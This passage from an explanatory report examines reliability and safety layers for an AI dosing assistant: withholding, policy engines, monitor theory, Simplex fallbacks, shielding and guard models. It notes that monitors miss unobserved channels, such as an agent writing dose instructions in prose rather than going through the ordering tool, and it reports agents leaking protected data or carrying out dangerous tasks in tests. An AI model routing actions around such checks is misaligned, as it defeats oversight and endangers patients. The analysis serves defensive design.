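| Model with a layer that withholds | 75 | 73 | 97% | 73% |
| Software copies where it can | 100 | 95 | 95% | 95% |

The withholding layer gives the highest accuracy and the lowest yield. It corrected none of the weights, so somebody must look up 25 of them by hand. Withholding may be the right choice for a dose, where a wrong value is worse than none, but the hospital should account for the extra work.

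In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported a benchmark of six reliability layers. Voting and self-correction recovered no accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks did better than paid models. The quality of the first extraction limited the pipeline's yield, because a layer that only filters cannot restore a value the model missed. The article advises engineers to replace generation with deterministic lookups where they can and to fix the extraction step before adding checks.

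A small test on a Taiwanese developer site shows the same pattern with voting. F24131128 (2026), in *DAY24替 Reliability Gate 加上 Answer Contract*, fixed the rules and scoring in advance, then compared the seven answers a model gave to each of 48 questions. The system released an answer only if enough of the seven agreed. It withheld 15 of the 17 wrong answers but also three correct ones, so it released only 30 answers, short of the target of 80% of the questions. These figures imply that the accuracy of released answers rose from 65% to 93%, while yield, the share of all questions given a correct answer, fell from 65% to 58%.

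The two errors that got through were "456 seconds" and "441 seconds", where the answer key had only the numbers. Voting could not catch either error because all seven answers agreed each time. A few lines of ordinary code could have corrected both by removing the word "seconds".

Other evidence suggests that a second model pass can sometimes correct errors. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), one model extracted values from documents. A grading model then used the same text to score each value and replace those it marked as wrong. This raised the share of values matching the reference answers from 73.3% to 80.5%. The paper suggests that checking a proposed value is easier than finding one from scratch. InfoQ's finding therefore does not always hold, though about one value in five was still wrong after grading.

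People can also correct the output a system withholds. *Relational Deep Dive* (2025) builds tables from documents and detects likely errors with small classifiers trained on the language model's internal states. One version of its method is designed to balance accuracy against the human effort needed for corrections.

Low yield can also be hard to see when a system fails to finish. The company micro1 tested software that extracts data from long documents. In the documents they completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.2% of individual values right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 91.7%, but they completed only 112 and 116 of the 225 documents. These were the shorter ones, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how the models would do on the rest. Several dedicated extraction products finished far more.

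### Requests with no fixed form

Most of what people ask an assistant does not fit a schema. A doctor might ask why a patient's kidney function has dropped, or how to explain the new dose to her family. Microsoft's team knew in advance which sections a shift summary needed, but nobody can list the fields of every possible answer to a doctor's questions.

One reply is that free text often contains only a few values that need protection. The model could write "Reduce the dose to [dose], because her clearance is [clearance]", and code would fill in the two numbers. Code could also reject any draft containing a number that isn't in the record. Neither measure would catch a sentence with the right numbers and bad advice, such as a remark that the lower dose is only a precaution and the doctor can ignore it.

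Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and much of each report is narrative. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism*, also from November 2026, sets out a design in which models draft these reports using facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them. Automated evaluations decide whether a draft can go forward, and people are also involved in the process. The software controls the release of the text but doesn't write it, which is a weaker form of ownership than Microsoft's merge. Some of the evaluators are also judges that can make mistakes.

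A fixed schema can also lose information when it works as intended. If the dosing record has no field for other medicines, it cannot hold the patient's two weeks of ibuprofen, even if the model noticed them. The designer could add a free-text field called "other concerns" that the doctor reads but no code acts on, much as the digest pipeline keeps its model's rationale. But the hospital cannot check that field the way it checks the dose, and a doctor may trust both equally because they appear on the same screen.

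## Safety constraints: rules outside the model or training inside it

A doctor can reject a dose that the assistant suggests on a screen. If the hospital lets the assistant send orders directly to the pharmacy, nobody reads the dose first, so something else has to stop an order above the maximum dose. One option is a policy engine, software that checks a proposed action against written rules and allows or refuses it. The other is to train the model, or a second model that checks its work, to recognise a harmful order.

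### How a policy engine decides

With a policy engine in place, the model can only propose an action. In the dosing case, an order would go through these steps:

1. The model writes the order as a structured record with fixed fields for the patient, drug, dose and unit.
2. The engine adds facts that it does not take from the model, such as which assistant is asking and what the patient has already received.
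3. The engine finds the rules that apply to this kind of action and evaluates them over the record and those facts.
4. It allows the order, refuses it or holds it for a pharmacist. Only an allowed order reaches the pharmacy.
5. It writes a log entry with the proposed order and the decision.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a design of this kind from the software company Redpanda. Every request starts out refused. A rule written by the owner of the data can make it eligible, and any further rule can only tighten the result. The outcomes have a fixed order:

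refuse < hold < allow

The engine takes the lowest outcome among the rules that apply, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. It refuses a held request if nobody decides in time. It also refuses requests if it can't load its rules.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a similar engine for agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of tool calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each request to a tool and evaluates it before allowing or denying access. Customers can write the rules in a language called Cedar. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a company limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce this requires an amount below 500, so the engine would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500.

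### What a monitor can enforce

A policy engine is a kind of monitor, a program that watches another program's steps and stops it before a forbidden one. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. Let σ be one run of the watched program, as a sequence of steps, and let P(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. A monitor sees only the steps so far in the current run. The rule must therefore judge each run by itself and meet two more conditions:

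- If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.
- If P is false for the steps so far, it stays false whatever steps follow.

The rule "No single dose above 200 mg" meets both conditions. "A pharmacist eventually reviews every order" does not, because the review could always happen later. A 24-hour deadline would make a violation detectable, but the engine still could not prevent it. Schneider makes this point about a rule limiting how many seconds a user may wait, because time keeps passing even if a monitor stops the program. The hospital's engine could at most refuse new orders while a review is overdue.

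Rules against leaking information fail for a different reason. Whether the assistant's replies reveal a diagnosis depends partly on what it would have written about a patient without that diagnosis, which the monitor can't observe. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the assistant read the diagnosis, but this also blocks harmless uses.

Even an enforceable rule covers only the steps that the monitor observes. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if somebody has identified every way the program can send a message. An order for tarvoxil that a nurse takes over the telephone would not reach the hospital's engine. The monitored program must also be unable to change the monitor's rules or memory.

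### From one dose to a day's total

Checking a per-dose cap requires only the record of one order. Suppose tarvoxil's label allows at most 200 mg per dose and 600 mg in 24 hours. If the assistant orders 200 mg every four hours, each dose is within the per-dose cap, but the total over 24 hours is 1,200 mg, twice the limit.

| Time | Proposed dose | Rule: at most 200 mg per dose | 24-hour total with this dose | Rule: at most 600 mg in 24 hours |
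|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 200 mg | Allow | 200 mg | Allow |
| 12:00 | 200 mg | Allow | 400 mg | Allow |
| 16:00 | 200 mg | Allow | 600 mg | Allow |
| 20:00 | 200 mg | Allow | 800 mg | Refuse |

The cap on each dose does not limit the day's total, because k orders can add up to 200k mg. To enforce the daily limit, the engine has to keep the total of the past 24 hours, T, as part of its state. It then allows a dose d only if

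d ≤ 200 and T + d ≤ 600

Schneider's theory permits this, since a monitor may carry information from one step to the next. The practical difficulty is keeping the total complete. AWS's engine can keep a running total under a threshold, but according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, it counts only what an agent has done within one session. If a day doctor and a night doctor each open a session, each session could allow 600 mg. The hospital would have to store the total with the patient's record and have the engine read it from there. Millstone and colleagues did not test rules about running totals, and they warn that such rules need a trustworthy, ordered history. A dose that a nurse gave but did not record would make the total too low.

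### Simplex and the safe fallback

Refusing an order is safe only if the patient can do without the dose. Aircraft engineers face a harder problem, because a plane can't stop in mid-air when its software issues a bad command. One solution is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. It combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can trust. Before a command from the complex controller takes effect, a monitor estimates the state it would lead to and rejects the command if the system might become unstable. Otherwise the command goes through, even if nobody can show it is the right one.

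Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting program. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but they can't prove it for a fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, remove or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, and Sha notes that this holds for any new sorting component, even a person. A hospital would want the same assurance each time it replaces its model.

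The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler second one, based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the plane within the range that the second one can handle. Sha also describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The pump as a whole has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient's decisions.

For tarvoxil, the fallback could be a standing dose that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. The guarantee would be weaker than in the sorting example, because code can fully check that a list is in order but can check only that a dose is within limits.

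### Shielding and planning ahead

Shielding applies a similar division to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a "shield" before training starts, using safety rules in formal logic and a coarse model of how the environment responds to actions. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the learner's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

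A shield can also prevent violations that are still several steps away. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues model this problem as a game in which the system and its environment take turns. The shield permits only moves from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does.

Tarvoxil could need planning of this kind because weak kidneys clear it slowly. Suppose a fraction r of the drug is still in the body after a day and the patient takes the same dose d every day. The amount just after a dose then climbs towards

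d / (1 − r)

That is 1.33 times the daily dose with healthy kidneys (r = 0.25) and four times with weak kidneys (r = 0.75). Both patients take the same daily total, so a limit on that total would not distinguish them. An engine that acted only after a blood test showed a dangerous level would be too late, since the drug takes days to clear. To block a dose in time, it would need a model of how fast this patient clears tarvoxil.

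The shield's guarantee depends on that model, which must allow for everything the real environment might do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. Its demonstrations use small grid worlds, where an agent must avoid lava or a pursuer. There is no comparably complete model of a hospital ward, so a policy engine there can usually enforce only simpler limits.

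### Rules for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, before an agent transfers money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and asks the user to confirm if not. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

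The team tested the rules on an agent that controls a household robot. Without them, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as those that break things. The rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, but success on safe tasks also fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule let the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to wet. This protects a laptop, but it also stops the robot from watering an unlisted plant.

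In a second test, an agent received 750 risky instructions to write and run code. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. In two categories they flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rate is 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

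The team wrote these rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the results may not hold for risks that nobody has described. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from examples caught 71% of the dangerous household tasks.

Redpanda's test shows a larger loss of usefulness. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on imitation versions of two business systems. They counted a failure if protected data reached the agent, a protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The boundary reduced the failure rate in the main comparison from 57.6% to 0.2%. When the team gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the reduction was smaller, at 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The tasks included deliberate attacks, so 57.6% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

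The agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests, down from 79.1%. Some of the lost answers presumably relied on data that the agents should not have had, because the share of trials with both a useful answer and no leak rose by about 22 points. Redpanda designed the test and sells the production version of this software, and the *AgentSpec* team also tested its own system, so both sets of results are weaker evidence than independent tests would be.

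### Checking text against logic

A policy engine needs an action with fields, but much of what the assistant produces is text. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks are designed to apply exact rules to text (*What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*). The customer uploads a document, and AWS's software turns it into logical rules and a list of variables. A language model translates each reply into values for those variables, and logic software checks whether the values are consistent with the rules.

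Suppose a reply recommends the full dose of tarvoxil for a patient with a clearance of 28. A language model translates the reply into "clearance = 28" and "dose = full", which contradict the rule that a clearance below 30 calls for half the dose. The logical step is exact and shows which rule the reply broke, so a pharmacist can follow the reasoning. But the language model can translate the reply incorrectly.

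The verdict "valid" covers only what the variables capture. In an AWS example, a student writes that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check might accept this if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks also only return findings, so they become a firm limit only if the customer's software uses those findings to decide whether to show the reply.

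In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and it repeated the 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). This is the seller's best-case figure, and a hospital could not use it to work out how many wrong replies would get through. The results also depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). Byron Cook, who leads AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, acknowledged in an interview with Nihill, *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, that the method may work less well in ambiguous situations and that people still decide what should be true.

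### The case for learned constraints

Many harms are ambiguous in this way. Suppose the assistant also writes take-home instructions for patients, and it tells a nearly blind woman who lives alone to measure 4 ml of tarvoxil syrup with a syringe. The dose is within every limit, and the order has no field for eyesight. The hospital could add one, but the next case might depend on a patient's memory or on a grandchild in the house. A model trained on a wide range of text may detect the problem without a rule for it. People who favour learned constraints conclude that a system needs a general sense of harm, which only training can give it.

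Developers can train the main model to decline harmful requests, or train a separate guard model to judge its output. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) takes the second approach with PolicyGuard-4B, a small model that decides whether a record of an agent's actions breaks a written policy. The paper's test set has 59,997 pairs of policies and records. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model reasons about each policy separately before it gives a verdict. It is supposed to consider only what the policy covers, without adding its own standards. Such a guard could apply a new hospital policy without retraining.

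*SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 guard models on policies supplied in the prompt and found them "far from reliable". The models had particular trouble when one rule depended on another or when the policy defined new concepts. Hospital policies often have both features, such as a dose limit with an exception for dialysis and a local definition of "stable". Checking the rules one at a time helped.

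Developers can also put the rules in the main model's prompt. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) of AWS did this for questions about company accounts. Software translated accounting and regulatory requirements into more than 80 formal rules, such as the definition of return on assets, and the system put as many as would fit in the prompt. *VERAFI* calls these rules "soft constraints" because nothing outside the model checks the answer against them.

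| System | Factually correct |
|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 52.4% |
| With a calculator, code and web search | 90.4% |
| With the rules in the prompt as well | 94.7% |

Most of the gain came before the rules were added. Another language model graded the answers, and the questions covered only four companies. The published retrieval hit rates are all multiples of 1/21, allowing for rounding, which suggests there were only about 21 questions. In that case, the 4.3 points that Akinfaderin and Subramanian credit to the rules amount to less than one question.

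*Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checkers, objects that learned judges can be sound only with some probability. A sound checker never accepts something that breaks the rules. According to the paper, even strong learned judges let through more violations than its limit of 1%. Supporters of learned constraints can answer that soundness concerns only the written rules, so an exact checker would pass the blind woman's instructions every time.

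### Using both, and replacing the model

The hospital can use both approaches if the learned layer can only add refusals. Schneider's theory implies that blocking more runs never breaks a rule that a monitor can enforce, so a guard model that wrongly refuses an order leaves the 600 mg limit intact. If the guard could waive the limit for patients whose notes seemed to justify it, the limit would be only as reliable as the guard. Exceptions should go to the pharmacist instead. The drawback is that wrongful refusals add up. If the engine wrongly blocks 4% of good orders and the guard blocks a different 5%, together they block 9%.

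The layers also differ in what they still guarantee when the hospital replaces the main model and leaves everything else alone.

| Layer | Guarantee with the new model | What the hospital should test again |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | No order that breaks a written rule gets through, if every order passes through the engine and its data are right | Whether the new model fills in the fields correctly, and how many good orders the engine blocks |
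| Logic check on text | The same rules apply to the translated values | Whether the translation still works on the new model's wording |
| Separate guard model | None, although its weights are unchanged | How many harmful replies it misses |
| Rules in the prompt | None | Whether the new model follows them |
| Safety training in the main model | None, because the new model has had different training | Its behaviour on harmful and harmless requests |

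The policy engine's practical value depends on how the new model behaves, even though its guarantee does not. Millstone and colleagues point out that their boundary can't control the agent's final prose. Suppose the old model always used the ordering tool, while the new one more often writes "give another 200 mg at midnight" in its reply to the doctor. Fewer orders would then reach the engine, and its log would contain fewer refusals even if patients were receiving more tarvoxil. To notice this, the hospital would have to compare the log with the doses patients actually received.

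## Can facts be separated from reasoning?

When the hospital replaces its model, the new one may have learned less pharmacology, especially if it is smaller. That would matter little if a model could reason well about a field by looking up facts it had never learned. To do that, it has to find the right documents and draw the right conclusions from them, and it might be good at only one of these.

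The answer also depends on what counts as a fact. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual knowledge, which concerns a particular named person, place or thing, from domain-general knowledge, such as arithmetic or the idea of a university. By that definition, tarvoxil's threshold is a fact, while the principle that a drug builds up when the kidneys can't clear it is general knowledge. A designer could move the threshold out of the model and leave the principle in. Ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys is harder to classify. It concerns a named drug, but a model may need to know it to realise that it should look something up.

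### A small model that looks everything up

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a model of this kind at a conference in San Francisco in June 2025. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), his ideal is "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with access to every tool and room for a trillion tokens of input. It wouldn't matter whether the model knew the facts of a problem. He called today's models "very slow, expensive, very broken" when people use them as databases. He also said OpenAI was not about to release his ideal model, so this was a research direction rather than a result.

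A trillion tokens is more than 300 times the Wikipedia text that Zhao and colleagues used to train their models. If a model could take in that much text at once, software could give it every drug label and the patient's whole record. The model would not need to choose what to search for, but it would still have to find the relevant sentence.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has a similar proposal, which he calls a "cognitive core". *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* describes it as a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in return for capability. In *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, Gawronsky quotes him saying the model would have to look facts up but "knows that it doesn't know".

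In 2024 remarks reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Karpathy also argued that nobody can simply train one on ordinary text, because examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He expected models to grow before they could shrink, because only large models could rewrite the data into a better form.

### A planner trained without answers

Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, tried this on a small scale at the company Integral AI. They used a large model, GPT-5.2, to write training examples for a small one, Qwen3-8B. For each of 1,596 questions, GPT-5.2 wrote a plan but no answer:

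P(q) = (R, F)

Here q is the question, R is a list of reasoning steps and F is a list of facts to look up. For the question "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?", the plan is to look up the company's chief executive, check whether the name is Musk's, look up his start date and today's date, and calculate the difference. The team checked by hand that the plans contained no answers or retrieved evidence, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write similar plans.

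When a user asks a question, the trained planner writes a plan, and software sends the plan's search requests to Google. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B extracts a short fact from each set of search results, does any calculations needed and writes the final answer, with instructions to use only what the search found.

The team tested the system on SEAL-0, the hardest part of SealQA, a benchmark for models that search the web. SEAL-0 has 111 questions, such as how many basketball players have scored at least 60 points in a regular-season NBA game since 2023. Its makers revised each question until several strong models failed it repeatedly. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

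| System | Correct, of 111 | Accuracy | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone, with reasoning | 2 | 1.8% | 159.9 s |
| Search with an untrained planner, with reasoning | 4 | 3.6% | 107.9 s |
| Search with an untrained planner, without reasoning | 7 | 6.3% | 41.1 s |
| Search with the trained planner, without reasoning | 12 | 10.8% | 27.8 s |

Training the planner therefore led to five more correct answers, in a single run. When the untrained planner could reason, it often wrote faulty plans and got stuck in loops, so learning to write valid plans may account for much of the benefit of training. The team calls its result near the state of the art, but compares it with scores from 2025, in which most models got between 0% and 5.4% and the best, OpenAI's o3 with ChatGPT's search, got 17.1%.

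The experiment also provides little evidence about a reasoner without facts. Only the fine-tuning examples lacked answers, and Qwen3-8B retained everything from its earlier training. Even a query for a chess grandmaster's date of birth draws on facts from that training, such as what a grandmaster is. There was no second planner trained on the same plans with the answers included, so the scores cannot show whether leaving them out helped.

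### Knowing enough to ask

Critics of the pure reasoner can point to the patient on ibuprofen, because a model that didn't know about the danger would have no reason to search for it. The Integral AI planner might be particularly prone to this, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to request only the minimum set of facts needed to answer the question.

Supporters can reply that the model needs only the general fact that drugs can interact. It could then check every medicine in the notes against tarvoxil, or ordinary code could do so from the medication list. A patient on ten other drugs would require ten lookups. The proof by Houliston and colleagues supports this reply, since their model could query new names without growing.

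A checklist still covers only the kinds of danger its writer thought of. A search through the patient's drugs would miss a danger from grapefruit juice, which affects how the body handles some medicines. Somebody or something must also recognise that Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen if the notes say that the patient "has been living on Nurofen".

Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much prior knowledge helps a model find things. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated more than 6,000 linked documents in two versions. One version used real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The structure was identical, so the benefit of having learned the real facts is

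KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is the score with real names, P_S is the score with synthetic names, and KA stands for "knowledge advantage".

Gu and colleagues tested six models on 1,200 questions that combine facts from several documents, such as who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. They scored answers using F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the words match those of the correct answer. Without documents, the models scored about 20 with real names and almost zero with synthetic ones. When given ten documents, including all the necessary ones, the models did at least as well with synthetic names as with real ones. Gu and colleagues think that remembered facts can distract a model from the documents it is given.

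The advantage returned when the models depended on a search. Compared with having no documents, a single search widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, possibly because a system that links Reynolds with Vancouver can go straight to the page about the city, while a system that has no information about him must find his birthplace first. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively but did not close it, and the search still found fewer of the necessary documents in the synthetic world.

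In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When they saw only the names of the links, GPT-5-mini and the two Kimi K2 models succeeded about 30 percentage points more often with real names. Showing the text of each page narrowed this gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini. In 48% of steps with real names and no page text, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning included something it had not yet seen. For example, a model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area might choose Ghent because it knows both are in Belgium.

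For the hospital, these results suggest that a model could use tarvoxil's label well without having seen the drug's name in training, but that finding the warning about ibuprofen would be harder. However, the models in the experiment kept all their general knowledge, including that people are born in cities and that cities can have namesakes, so it doesn't test whether a model could reason about drugs without having learned any pharmacology.

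### Statements that are both facts and consequences

It is also unclear which statements a designer should remove. A model could look up a theorem as a fact or derive it from axioms. In the dosing case, "If creatinine doubles, estimated clearance halves" is a useful fact about the Cockcroft–Gault formula, but anyone who has the formula can work it out. If the formula stayed in the training text, removing that sentence would not remove the knowledge, but removing the formula as well would take away a tool for reasoning about kidneys.

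Birth dates are easier to separate from reasoning because a model can't calculate them from a rule. The Cornell models kept facts of this sort in a database. Their success may not carry over to a science, where many facts follow a pattern, like the facts that Houliston and colleagues tied to family names.

A system can also store methods outside the model. *ToolLibGen* (2025) builds a library of tools from problems people have already solved. In its experiments, tools improved answers only when they contained useful knowledge or methods, and the ability to run code was not the key factor. The library raised performance on new problems by 2–3%. A hospital could therefore keep a procedure for dosing patients with weak kidneys outside the model, but the model would still have to recognise when the procedure applies.

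### Better answers and thinner arguments

A model that hands work to a tool may reason less carefully about what remains. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, ACL 2026) studied this and found that tools made answers up to 19.3 percentage points more accurate, but a judge preferred the reasoning without tools up to 41.5% more often.

The team collected 1,679 competition math problems for which Python code helps but is not enough, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 received the two solutions in random order and scored each for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. The solution with the lower average error won. The comparison covered only problems with correct final answers.

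| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Judge preferred the solution without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

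The two headline figures come from different models. o4-mini gained 19.3 points with code, and the judge slightly preferred its solutions with code. The 41.5% is for GPT-4.1-mini, which became less accurate with code. It means that 58.6 is 41.5% larger than 41.4, and the same calculation gives about 10% for the average model. The two models that gained most from code, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were also the only two whose reasoning the judge preferred when they used it. The figures therefore do not show that a large gain in accuracy requires worse reasoning.

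There is better support for the milder claim that models skip more steps of reasoning when they use code. All seven models left out more of the steps in the reference solution with code than without it, 48.8% on average compared with 46.2%, although this measure also counts steps as missing when a solution takes another valid route. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Its script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model took this as strong evidence that there were no others. All three are correct, but a search up to some limit can't rule out sets of larger numbers. The model could have completed the proof by showing that if the smallest number is 7 or more, any two of the products add up to more than the third.

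Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions that their measures had flagged as risky, and found this kind of shortcut in 54.3% of them. The sample was selected, and GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The team tested only a code interpreter, so the results may not apply to a model that looks up drug labels.

The habit seems partly correctable. Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code only as a source of hints improved its reasoning, as rated by the judge, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Fine-tuning it on pairs of better and worse solutions improved the reasoning more and left accuracy at 27.6%.

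Other studies found that tools can make answers worse. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, report that when a question contains distracting text, the format for calling tools can hurt a model's performance more than the tools help it. In *ReVision* (2026), tools improved a large Qwen model's overall accuracy on all six sets of image questions, but also led it to replace some correct answers with wrong ones. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) found that current methods of strengthening a model's reasoning also make it hallucinate more when it uses tools. This is a more direct problem for Altman's proposal, because a model that knows almost nothing would depend on tools for nearly everything.

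### Measuring knowledge and reasoning separately

Two studies have tried to separate knowledge from reasoning inside a model. Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions in two ways. In "fast" mode, a model gave only the letter of its answer. In "slow" mode, it wrote out its reasoning first. They then defined

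knowledge = A_fast

reasoning = A_slow − A_fast

where A is accuracy in each mode. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, reasoning added an average of 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but only 0.5 in biology and medicine. In political science it cost 3.0 points. Yang and colleagues explain that a model without the necessary facts cannot reason its way to them and may talk itself out of a correct answer. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, overturned 52.6% of its correct fast answers, while the one with 70 billion overturned 7.2%.

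These definitions put some answers in the wrong category. One of the paper's examples is a question about how many ways a department can assign 20 courses to ten professors, two each. If a model picks the right formula without writing out any steps, the paper counts the answer as knowledge, though the model may have worked it out within its layers. Gekhman and colleagues found that written reasoning also helps models recall simple facts, so some of what Yang and colleagues count as reasoning is recall. Each question has four options, so lucky guesses count as knowledge too.

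The team also compared the models' internal vectors in the two modes. The vectors were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones, so the paper places knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the lower layers might look alike only because both modes start from the same question.

*Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, ACL 2025) takes another approach, in which models label each step of an answer with a special token for either recalling knowledge or reasoning. The researchers report better benchmark scores and say the labels make it easier to find the source of an error. An engineer could use such labels to decide which statements to check against a database. However, the same weights produce both kinds of step, and neither study removed facts from a model to test whether it could still reason.

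### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare two models of the same size with the same training, except that one model's training would leave out the facts of a particular field. Both models would then get the same searchable library for that field and answer the same questions, both with all the necessary documents supplied and when they have to find the documents themselves. Some questions should depend on a fact they don't hint at, such as a dosing question whose answer depends on ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys.

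If the two models did equally well in both conditions, facts would be separable from reasoning in that field. If the uninformed model did worse only when it had to search, it could reason but could not work out what to search for, and a hospital might compensate with checklists or a very long input. If it did worse even when given the right documents, reasoning in that field would depend on having learned the facts.

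Researchers could repeat the test and remove more information each time, starting with drug names and numbers and ending with principles such as how kidneys clear drugs. This would show how much a model must keep in its weights. The models would need to be much larger than Cornell's, which were too small to reveal a loss of reasoning ability.

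## Choosing between memory and tool, and using the result

However much a hospital moves out of its model, the model will still contain some pharmacology. It could answer a question about tarvoxil from memory or from the hospital's table, and engineers call the choice between them routing. Even an error-free table helps only if the model consults it and reports the result correctly.

### Ways to route a request

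The hospital can hard-code the choice between memory and tool. If a doctor picks a drug from a menu and presses "check dose", software looks up the threshold every time. This works only when requests arrive in a known form. If the doctor types a question in her own words, the system first has to identify it as a question about a dose.

A trained classifier can choose between the model's memory and a tool. Karpas and colleagues built a router that chose a module based on the request itself. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, trained a small network that reads the language model's internal vector for the last token and predicts whether the model would fail without help. They tested it on questions about people and things that users had mentioned in real chats. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B made the choice itself, it searched for 30% of the questions and scored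 0.72. With the classifier, it searched for 72% and scored 0.76, the same as when it searched every time.

On a set of arithmetic word problems, however, the classifier lowered a Mistral model's score from 0.51 to 0.43. It predicts whether the model needs help, but calling a tool helps only if the model can also use it well, and the team could not predict that reliably. The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, so a hospital could not add it to a closed model.

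The third option is to let the model decide. Software puts a description of each tool in the prompt, and the model either writes a call or answers directly. According to Wang and colleagues, the descriptions all fit in the prompt when there are five to ten tools. With hundreds of tools, a search program has to shortlist the relevant ones first.

The wording of the instructions can influence which source a model uses. In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), an agent could take values from a curated table or a corrupted one. When the curated table came first in the instructions and the other appeared only in the last paragraph, the agent used the curated table in all 30 runs. This is encouraging, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

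### Toolformer's filter

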